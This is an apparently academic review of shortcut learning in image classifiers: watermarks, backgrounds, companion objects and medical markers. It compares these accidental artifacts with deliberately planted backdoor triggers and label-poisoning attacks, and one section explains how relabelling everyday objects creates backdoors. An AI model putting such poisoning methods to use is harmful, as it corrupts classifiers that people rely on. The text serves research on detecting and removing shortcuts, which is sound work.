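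For Latin letters, the classes with the highest scores included "web site" and "book jacket". Web pages and book covers normally have text on them, so letters are useful evidence for these classes. Brooms have no such connection with Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues therefore count the response to Chinese characters as a shortcut, but not necessarily the response to Latin letters. The network can still mislabel a dog with a caption as a web site by giving too much weight to the letters, but text is a real feature of web sites, and training the network to ignore it would make it worse at recognising web sites.

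Cardboard boxes often have print on them, so it would be reasonable for text to count slightly in favour of "carton". That could explain the small rises with English text in Li and colleagues' table, but it doesn't justify the response to a seller's name laid over the whole photograph.

The sensitivity also passes to models that developers build on top of an ImageNet network, so a model could respond to watermarks even if the developer's own training images contain none. Developers often save effort by keeping the pretrained network fixed, using its last internal layer as a list of features, and training only a new output layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with the DenseNet-161 network and a different dataset, Caltech-256, and some of the new outputs responded strongly to Chinese characters. Dropping the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters made the response much weaker, and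 they could drop up to 10% without a significant loss of accuracy.

### Models that learn from web captions

CLIP learns by matching pictures from the web with their captions. It can then classify a new picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. All three CLIP models that Li and colleagues tested were still better at recognising cartons with the watermark, by 12 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that the carton shortcut does not come only from ImageNet.

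Their explanation is that LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions used to train two of these models, also contains carton pictures with such watermarks. They regard this as the first real-world example of a shortcut in a dataset with billions of pictures. The evidence is only suggestive, because they show examples from LAION but do not report what share of its cartons have a watermark, and the rise comes from six to eight validation pictures. The average "carton" probability on cartons also rose by 12 and 14 points for the two LAION models, but by less than 2 points for the third, which was trained on OpenAI's own collection of web pictures.

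The results are clearer for pictures of objects other than cartons, where the watermark raised CLIP's average "carton" probability by at most 0.03 points. So the watermark doesn't make CLIP mistake other objects for cartons. At most, CLIP learned to treat Chinese text as further evidence of a carton when the picture already shows one. The watermark still lowered CLIP's accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points.

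Training on ImageNet's labels seems to make the shortcut stronger. SWAG was first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. In Li and colleagues' tests, its carton accuracy rose by 8 points when only the last layer had learned ImageNet's classes and by 18 points when the whole network had. The average "carton" probability on cartons rose by 13 and 20 points, respectively. More web data offered some protection in these experiments, but fine-tuning on images containing the artifact undid part of it. The experiments cover classifiers that choose from a fixed list, not vision-language models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, for which reading overlaid text is often part of the task.

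### Training a network to ignore the watermark

Anders and colleagues call their remedy Class Artifact Compensation. One version continues training the network on altered pictures. It cuts the watermark out of an affected picture, which gives a mask and a pattern like those of a planted trigger. It then stamps the watermark on a share of the training pictures from every class, such as 20% or 50%, without changing their labels. Because the watermark now appears with all classes, it no longer helps the network predict the label, and the network has to rely on other features.

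Anders and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its training pictures and trained a separate network. All the networks were about 99% accurate on a test set with the same proportion of coloured pictures. When every test picture was coloured, the worst network's accuracy fell to 10% because it gave the same answer to everything. Other networks were hardly affected, even though their training data had the same proportion of coloured pictures. After further training with coloured pictures of all digits, every network was close to 99% accurate on the fully coloured test set.

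Anders and colleagues continued training VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes, once with the stamped pictures (the compensated network) and once without them (the control). They then tested both networks with the artifact on every validation picture. For the Chinese watermark from the carton class, the compensated network was clearly more accurate than the control, and its accuracy on clean pictures did not visibly decline, though they show this result only as a plot. For the cutting pattern from the jigsaw puzzles, they report that the control's accuracy collapsed, while the compensated network's recovered to about 50%.

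The garbage-truck and Alibaba watermarks barely affected either network, so there was little to compensate for. The garbage-truck result surprised Anders and colleagues because that watermark had been bright in the heatmaps. It fits the later finding that a conspicuous watermark can be bright in a heatmap yet have little influence on the network's answer. The Alibaba watermark may have had little effect because it is in the corner, which random cropping of training pictures often cuts off.

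The other version of the remedy needs no further training of the network. It looks for the artifact in the activations $a$ of one internal layer, which form a long list of numbers. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of pictures with the artifact from those of clean pictures of the same class. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1 along which the two sets differ. If $z$ is the average activation of the clean pictures, the method replaces $a$ with

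$$a' = a - \big(v^\top (a - z)\big)\, v$$

For example, if clean pictures average 2 along $v$ and a picture with the artifact has a value of 9, the method changes the 9 to 2 and leaves the values along all other directions unchanged.

Anders and colleagues tested this on the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. They added the direction for "mannequin head" to the activations of validation pictures from 100 classes, and scaled each picture's outputs so that the largest had size 1. At one middle layer, the average output for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the average for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. With the correction, the averages were 0.87 and 0.11.

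These numbers overstate how well the method works, because it removes the same direction that the experimenters had just added. They show that the correction can undo such a change, but not that $v$ represents mannequin heads. Anders and colleagues used heatmaps to check whether the direction represents the intended artifact, and found that this depends on the layer and the artifact. For example, the stole pictures with rounded corners all show the same person in the same blue stole. No method can learn from these pictures alone whether to remove the corners or the stole, and at a late layer the correction mostly removed the stole.

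### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Anders and colleagues compensated for one artifact at a time, but a class can have several. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens to the others when one is corrected. They pasted cars onto town or country backgrounds and added an object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell town cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

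An ordinarily trained network was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the usual mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, by 11.2 points when only the object was wrong, and by 69.2 points when both were wrong. Li and colleagues then tried methods that use labels for one of the shortcuts to correct for it. One of these methods discards pictures until every combination of car and object is equally common. A network trained this way no longer lost accuracy when the object was wrong, but it lost 60.2 points when the background was wrong.

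This makes sense because the background is still right 95% of the time once the object carries no information about the car. The method also keeps only about a tenth of the training pictures, leaving fewer examples of car shapes to learn from, which may explain part of the increase. The smaller training set can't explain all of the increase, since a method that keeps every picture and gives more weight to the worst-performing groups also raised the loss for a wrong background, to 31.4 points.

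The evidence for ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean watermarks on the training pictures. The accuracy drop on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the drop from a changed background grew only from 5.19 to 5.34 points, which may be due to chance. Training against reliance on backgrounds or on surface texture increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures.

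Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and another layer estimates which alteration a new picture has and weights the outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, it reduced the accuracy lost when both cues were wrong from 69.2 to 5.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced reliance on the watermark, textures and backgrounds. However, the developer has to know in advance which shortcuts to include. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), any collection of such edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and there was still no theory of when removing one shortcut strengthens another. A network that no longer relies on Chinese characters may therefore still have other shortcuts, and they may be stronger than before.

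### The watermark compared with a planted trigger

Gu and colleagues' yellow sticker worked on nine in ten stop signs. The Chinese watermark raised ResNet-50's average "carton" probability to only 7.6% and had far less effect on the other models, so it is a very weak universal trigger for "carton". Its effect could still be strong in a few classes, since the average would be about the same if the model classified every picture in 75 of the 1,000 classes as "carton". Li and colleagues show a pencil sharpener that is classified as a carton when they add the watermark, but they do not report how many other pencil sharpeners are. A backdoor for a single victim class therefore remains possible, and a count for each class would show whether one exists.

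The planted sticker and the watermark are more alike on pictures without the trigger. The sticker lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Nobody has an ImageNet without watermarks to make the same comparison, but Li and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 allows a similar one. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 76.32% with the random watermarks in training and 76.39% without them. Overall accuracy would therefore not reveal the watermark either.

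An attacker wants pictures with the trigger to be misclassified as one chosen class, whereas ResNet-50's mistakes on watermarked pictures seem to be spread over many classes. Anders and colleagues expect artifacts to be weaker than planted triggers in general. An artifact appears together with the real object during training, so training never requires the network to weight one above the other. In dirty-label poisoning, the trigger appears on objects of other classes, and the network can predict the altered label only if the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture.

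They illustrated the difference with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In one version, they put a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels on 25% of the aeroplanes. In the other, they put it on 10% of all pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to "aeroplane". They trained a small network on each version and looked for unusual pictures among those labelled "aeroplane". For this they used a method from backdoor research that finds the direction $u$ in which the network's internal activations $a_i$ vary most, and scores each picture by its distance from the average $\bar a$ along that direction:

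$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)^\top u\big)^2$$

The score separated the pictures with the patch perfectly when their labels had been changed (AUROC 1.0), but barely better than chance when they had not (AUROC just above 0.5). Anders and colleagues take this to show that artifacts are harder to detect than backdoors. But they do not report how often either network labelled other pictures as aeroplanes when the patch was present, so the network trained on correctly labelled pictures may not have learned the patch. An attacker using clean-label poisoning would also produce the same artifact. The experiment therefore separates wrongly labelled pictures from correctly labelled ones, and it would not distinguish a clean-label attack from an accidental watermark, such as a carton factory's name on its photographs.

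## Backgrounds, companion objects and medical markers

Besides text, a classifier can learn to rely on the meadow behind a cow, the feeder beside a hummingbird or a metal marker on an X-ray. Tao and colleagues' definition counts such an artifact as a trigger if someone can add it to other pictures and change most of the predictions, while a person still recognizes the same subject in each picture.

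### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. A program traced the outline of each object, and the researchers discarded test pictures with bad outlines. They made the backgrounds by covering the object in other pictures with copies of a strip of its surroundings. Each object received a background from its own class in one version of the test set and from a random class in another.

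When the background is replaced, the mask $m$ in the stamping formula is 0 on the object and 1 everywhere else, and the pattern $d$ is the new background. Unlike a sticker's mask, which can be the same for every picture, this mask has to follow each object's outline. Someone who controls the scene can photograph the object somewhere else instead of editing the picture.

The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet.

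| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background without the object | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy even when the background fits, probably because pasting leaves rough edges and other traces. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare objects pasted onto unsuitable backgrounds with objects pasted onto fitting ones, not with the original images. Accuracy was lower on unsuitable backgrounds by 14.3 points for the nine-class network and 6.0 points for the ImageNet network. Both networks were about 76% accurate on unsuitable backgrounds, so the ImageNet network's smaller gap comes from its lower accuracy on fitting ones.

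These are averages over many backgrounds, whereas a trigger is one pattern that works on many pictures. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class, but the background could differ from object to object. The strongest single insect background made the network label 52% of the objects from other classes as "insect", which is an attack success rate in the usual sense. Most insect backgrounds had much lower rates. 52% is well below the nine in ten that Gu and colleagues reached with their sticker, but nobody had designed this background or changed a label to make it work.

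People can easily recognize an object against a new background, as with the cow on a beach. But Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, particularly when an object is blurred. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would lose some useful information.

Making the training set 16 times as large with pictures of the same kind raised accuracy, but the gap between suitable and random backgrounds stayed almost the same. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points, but lowered it somewhat on unaltered ones. This method uses the same idea as stamping a watermark on pictures of every class, which is to stop the classifier from using the feature to tell classes apart.

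Researchers are still measuring how much recognition depends on an object's surroundings. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes control images in which a cut-out object appears on plain black, plain white or a random texture with a photograph-like mix of coarse and fine detail. A network may do badly on a plain black background simply because it is unusual, so using three backgrounds makes it easier to tell whether the missing context is to blame.

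### Objects that accompany a class

In ImageNet's training set, 15% of the hummingbird images show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. A network may learn to associate feeders with hummingbirds, which does little harm as long as it also relies on the bird itself. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call such a feature harmful if the network predicts the class when the feature appears without the object.

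They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful features, starting from the last internal layer of a ResNet-50. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of that layer's 2,048 neurons and $w_k$ their weights for class $k$. The products $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$ add up to the class's score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions $v_l$ along which these products vary most among the training pictures of the class. Hummingbird pictures with a feeder differ from the others in a consistent way, so one of the directions can correspond to the feeder. The contribution of each direction to the score is

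$$\alpha_l(x) = \big(\mathbf{1}^\top v_l\big)\; v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big), \qquad f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score, $\bar\psi_k$ is the average of the products over the class's training pictures, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and $c_k$ is the same for every picture.

To find out what a direction responds to, the researchers altered a plain grey picture, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. With an ordinary network, the result would look like noise, so they used a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes, which produces recognisable shapes. For one hummingbird direction, the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird. Trigger inversion is similar but targets the class as a whole instead of a single direction.

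A researcher then examined ten directions per class, each with its generated picture, five training pictures and their heatmaps. A direction counted as harmful if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training pictures contained that thing, and the heatmaps were brightest outside the class object. The review took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes. An earlier search by another group, using a different network and looser criteria, listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes, so the count depends a good deal on the definition.

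Neuhaus and colleagues tested 100 of these features on real photographs. For each feature, they picked 75 pictures from Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the feature but not the class object. The network classified all 75 pictures of ice hockey players without a visible puck as "puck". According to the researchers, the puck is so small in ImageNet's pictures that the network had never learned to recognise it. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network from 2022, classified most pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill" (the paper reports 71% in one place and 76% in another).

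These shares are too high to serve as estimates for ordinary photographs, because a picture entered the collection only if at least two of four networks had already assigned it to the class. The researchers also ran a small check without this filter, using ten pictures per feature. Their ResNet-50 classified 6 of 10 feeders as hummingbirds, 8 of 10 canal and building scenes as gondolas, and 7 of 10 American flags as flagpoles. The individual rates are very uncertain with so few pictures, but the combined 21 out of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance, given 1,000 possible classes.

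Even the unfiltered test is easier to pass than a test of a backdoor trigger, which has to override an object that has its own class. ImageNet's usual list of classes contains no bird feeder, so the network has to give a picture of one some other label, and "hummingbird" is a fairly sensible guess. Neuhaus and colleagues show a few cases where a feeder does override another object. For example, four networks classify bees on a feeder as a hummingbird, though "bee" is an ImageNet class. They do not report how often this happens.

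Researchers used an image generator to add only a class's companion feature to existing pictures, such as graffiti for "freight car" or a water jet for "fireboat", and the classifier's predictions changed to that class. The generator made a new edit for each picture, guided by the classifier's probability for the target class, so the experiment doesn't show that one fixed piece of graffiti would work on every picture.

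The decomposition of the score also suggests a repair. If a harmful direction adds to the class's score, the researchers subtract its contribution, and if it lowers the score, they leave it alone:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\ \text{harmful}} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

If the feeder accounts for 4 points of a hummingbird score of 12, the corrected score is 8. In the unfiltered check, this correction reduced the number of wrong answers from 21 to 7, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%.

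Training on more classes also helped. The researchers measured AUROC, here the probability that a network gives a higher class probability to a real picture of the class than to a picture with only the companion feature. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. That version has separate labels for flags and bird feeders, so a network can learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. A network with an AUROC this high can still make many mistakes. The ConvNeXt-L that classified most of the handwriting as "quill" had an AUROC of 0.93 on that class.

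### Markers in medical images

Hospitals leave traces on their images that are unrelated to the patient's illness. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to leave the ward. The software that labelled its images also counted cases where the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

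Because of this difference, a model can improve its score by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test images. A convolutional network trained on images from both reached 0.931. Within each hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. It scored 0.815 on the Indiana images.

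To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. Pneumonia always made up 5% of the total, but they varied how it was divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
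| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on images from the same two hospitals. The decline in performance on the Indiana images is less certain, because they included only 39 pneumonia cases and the error margins are wide.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided the image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or file compression may have made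 the hospital identifiable. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error. The researchers later found that the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed.

A token is easy to paste into another X-ray and would not change how a radiologist reads the lungs. Zech and colleagues did not test this kind of pasting, so its attack success rate is unknown. It would probably be low, because the rest of the image would still indicate the original hospital. Also, about two thirds of the images even at Mount Sinai had no pneumonia label, so identifying an image as coming from there would justify a higher estimate of pneumonia but not a near-certain one.

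DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same kind of reliance in networks that detect COVID-19. The shortcuts included text markers on the X-rays, according to the Allen School (2021), their computer science school. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts. For instance, in an example from Zech and colleagues, a network could learn to identify collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. It might do well at every hospital and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they do not have a tube yet.

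Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each check for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that a larger dataset is not necessarily better in this respect, and recommends checking for text annotations and differences in patient positioning before training.

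The coloured patches in some pictures of skin lesions resemble a sticker on a stop sign. They appear in the ISIC archive, a public collection used to train networks to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, whose investigators placed large, colourful patches next to healthy moles. In the version of the dataset described in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), half of the non-cancerous images have a patch. Standard networks rely on the patches and are less accurate on harmless lesions without one.

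The greater danger is a melanoma with a patch beside it, which a network might classify as harmless. Training does not discourage this mistake if patches appear only with harmless lesions. The 2025 study tested for it by blending five different patches, all new to the networks, into each of ten melanoma images. It compared a network trained on data with patches to one trained without them, using only melanomas that both had classified correctly. The second network is a control because unfamiliar objects can also disturb a network, as the watermarks on cats and dogs did. If only the first network changes its answer, the patches in its training data are the likely reason. However, ten melanomas are too few for a reliable attack success rate.

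### Ordinary photographs as poison

Bird feeders and coloured patches got into the training data without hostile intent, but an attacker can also use everyday objects as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020) showed this for face recognition, with items such as sunglasses and bandanas. These triggers need no image editing because a person can wear them. The researchers had to photograph volunteers with each object for the training data.

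In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) found that ImageNet and Open Images already contain many objects that appear often enough alongside other objects to serve as triggers, so an attacker only has to change the labels. In their example, if every photograph of a table with a pencil on it is labelled "chair", a network can learn that a pencil means "chair". Networks trained on relabelled Open Images photographs assigned about two thirds of new pictures with the trigger object to the chosen class. They also lost several points of accuracy on ordinary pictures, more than the road-sign model lost with its yellow sticker. The scanner Neural Cleanse missed most of these backdoors.

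The word "natural" in the title can mislead. It refers to how the trigger object got into the photograph, but the backdoor is injected, because somebody tampered with the labels. If the same photograph is labelled "table", it is just a picture of a table with a pencil on it. The pixels are identical in both cases, so the tampering can only be detected by comparing the picture with its label. Large datasets also contain honest labelling mistakes, but these are unlikely to give every table with a pencil the same wrong label.

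The table compares these artifacts with the Chinese watermark in ImageNet. The last row describes an injected backdoor.

| Artifact | Can someone add it to any picture? | How often does it change the prediction? | Does a person still see the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese watermark | Yes, as a fixed overlay | Rarely to "carton", whose mean probability rises to 7.6% in ResNet-50 | Yes |
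| Background | Yes, by cutting out the object or photographing it elsewhere | For 52% of other objects with the strongest insect background, far less with most | Yes, if the object is clear |
| Companion object | Usually, if there is room for it | Unknown when another labelled object is present; 21 of 30 pictures without the class object received the class | Yes, with one more object in view |
| Hospital marker on an X-ray | Yes for a metal token, less easily for traces of scanning and processing | Unknown, as Zech and colleagues ran no insertion test | Yes, if it leaves the lungs visible |
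| Coloured patch beside a mole | Yes | No reliable rate, but standard networks rely on the patch | Yes, if it leaves the mole visible |
| Everyday object in relabelled photographs | Yes, by placing it in the scene | For about two thirds of pictures in the Open Images experiments | Yes |

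## How training turns an artifact into a trigger

Two classifiers trained on the same horse pictures differed in whether they relied on the copyright tag, so an artifact's presence in the data does not by itself determine what a model learns from it. That also depends on the type of model, how well the artifact predicts the label, how often it occurs, and how easily a network can extract it from the pixels.

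### How informative a rare mark can be

Take an invented dataset of 1.28 million images, about the size of ImageNet, in which one class has 1,300 images. A mark appears on 130 of them and on 128 images from all the other classes together. An image picked at random has a probability of about 0.1% of belonging to the class. For an image with the mark, the probability is

$$\Pr(\text{class} \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{130}{130 + 128} \approx 50\%$$

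The mark strongly predicts the class because it is rare in other images, even though marked images of the class make up only about 0.01% of the dataset. If 1% of the other images also had the mark, a marked image would have only about a 1% chance of belonging to the class.

A classifier that weighed the evidence correctly would consider both the mark and the object in the picture. In the invented dataset, the mark is about 1,000 times as common inside the class as outside it (10% against 0.01%). It therefore multiplies the odds of the class by about 1,000, assuming that the mark is no more common with some objects than with others. If the rest of the picture leaves a 1% chance of the class, the mark raises it to 91%. If the rest leaves a one-in-a-million chance, the mark raises it to only 0.1%, and the prediction stays the same. The mark would thus change the prediction only when the rest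 of the picture is unclear. It becomes a strong trigger only if the network gives it more weight than these counts justify.

Attackers in published experiments often mark a much larger share of the data. In *Training with More Confidence*, a paper on removing backdoors during training, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) poisoned 0.5% to 20% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Even the lowest rate, 250 images, gave a 100% attack success rate. In the invented dataset, 0.5% would be 6,400 images, about 50 times the 130 marked images of the class.

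These rates do not show how few images an attack needs. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks can learn a pattern that appears on only a few training images of one class, based on experiments with 1 to 5,000 marked images. But marked images affect training differently from poisoned ones. Anders and colleagues pointed out that only a changed label forces the network to weight the trigger above the object, and the 130 marked images are correctly labeled. The 128 marked images from other classes weaken the trigger, because they teach the network to rely on the object when the mark suggests the wrong class.

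### Simple features and reliable features

Simplicity, as well as reliability, affects how networks weigh features. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the strength of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the best decision boundary needs when a model uses only that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one threshold, while a feature whose values alternate between the two classes in seven bands needs six.

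In one experiment, researchers put a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every picture in one class had a zero above a car, and every picture in the other had a one above a truck. A network trained without the digits could still tell the classes apart with 95.4% accuracy. Four standard networks trained on the combined pictures reached 100%. Shuffling the photographs among the test pictures hardly changed these networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

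The digit would therefore pass an insertion test almost perfectly, because these networks would classify a car with a one above it as a truck. Shah and colleagues also looked for one small change that would alter the predictions for many pictures. For one of the networks, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit. Trigger inversion is a similar search, so it would probably find the digit too.

A network can rely on an easy feature even when more reliable ones are available. In another experiment, which used lists of 50 numbers instead of images, a single threshold on one number predicted the label correctly 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly but followed the harder seven-band pattern. Small networks relied only on the simple number and were about 95% accurate on new data. After the researchers removed that number, the same networks learned the seven-band pattern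 and reached 100% accuracy.

These datasets are far simpler than a collection of photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the demonstrations use partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. The digit also appeared on every picture, whereas the copyright tag was on about 20% of the horse pictures, so a classifier has to use something else to recognize the rest.

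Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label, and its availability, the ease with which a model can extract it from the input. They drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape as a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 network relied more on the circle as it grew larger relative to the square. With the circle fixed at four times the size of the square, the network relied on the circle more than the best possible classifier would, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

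They suggest that networks may use backgrounds because backgrounds often cover more of the picture than the object does. Size cannot be the whole explanation for shortcuts, because a copyright tag is small. In their experiments with lists of numbers, a feature also became more available when its values covered a wider range. High contrast could give a small white tag a similar advantage, though they did not test tags.

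The bias towards the easy feature also depended on the type of network. Networks that only add and multiply by fixed weights had little or no bias. The bias appeared when the researchers added a single layer with a nonlinear step, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It grew with the number of layers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes ways to measure predictivity and availability in realistic datasets, where nobody has drawn the features by hand. Its measure of availability is based on how quickly a network learns the feature.

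### Gradient starvation

One explanation for these results is that a feature learned early can leave too little error for the others to correct. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The gradient determines how training changes each parameter to reduce the loss. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, a training picture's influence on this change is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5. If a watermark alone raises $p$ to 0.99 for a picture of a horse, $1 - p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the picture then contributes very little to learning what horses look like.

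Tachet des Combes and colleagues also worked out how frequency affects this process. Suppose that every picture of a class has feature A, that only a share $\lambda$ of them also has feature B, and that neither occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network gives every picture of the class a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the network's probability for a picture with only feature B is then limited to

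$$p(\text{only B}) \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

If B occurs in a tenth of the pictures and training continues to 99.99%, the limit is 72%. Feature B always indicates the correct class, but the network's predictions from it remain uncertain because A is already enough to classify most of the pictures that contain B.

The same effect can also work against shortcuts, although the result is usually taken as a warning about them. In the invented dataset, the object is in all of the class's pictures and the mark is in only a tenth of them, so the network will rely on the mark over the object only if it learns the mark much faster. That is plausible, because a mark looks nearly the same every time, while horses vary in pose, colour and distance. The effect may also explain why the pretrained network ignored the copyright tag. If the network already had good features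 for horses, there was little error left on the tagged pictures for the tag to reduce.

To demonstrate starvation, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dog pictures in a dataset and darkened all the cat pictures. A network trained on them was 100% accurate on new pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% accurate on unaltered ones, worse than guessing. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue, but brightness is also very easy to extract, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

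Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a precise definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data, which depends on the network as well as the pictures, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to another feature. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making the stronger feature even stronger weakens the network's response to the other one. This has been proved for a simplified model of a very wide network with two overlapping features of unequal strength.

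One experiment on shortcuts trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limited the expected accuracy from shape alone to 75%. The colour agreed with the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way on the coloured digits reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey digits.

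Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large outputs, which discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, though they had used the test data to choose the settings. On coloured pictures with no digit, the new network still followed the colour just as the ordinary network did, but with much less confidence. When there was a digit, its shape could therefore usually outweigh the colour.

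They compare the problem to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess, and they see the failure to learn chess as the harm. Following the arrows also creates a backdoor risk, because someone else can draw an arrow. A network that has learned both is safer only if it relies more on chess than on the arrow when the two conflict.

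### Watermarks added on purpose

In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) used shortcuts to try to make published images useless for training a classifier but still enjoyable for people. One of their methods blends the class number into each picture, in handwritten digits at half strength. An aeroplane in CIFAR-10 gets a zero, and a corgi in ImageNet gets 263. The handwriting varies from picture to picture, so the mark is not one fixed pattern. The labels stay correct, as in clean-label poisoning, but every training picture has a mark.

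The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on the marked pictures and tested them on clean ones. Compared with training on unmarked pictures, the best accuracy fell from above 70% to below 40% on CIFAR-10, and from above 50% to below 30% on ImageNet. The results from unmarked pictures are low for these datasets, which the researchers attribute to limited computing power or too little tuning, but they used the same training procedure in each comparison. Another method set an average of 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture to full brightness, in a pattern specific to each class, and also reduced accuracy to 40% or less.

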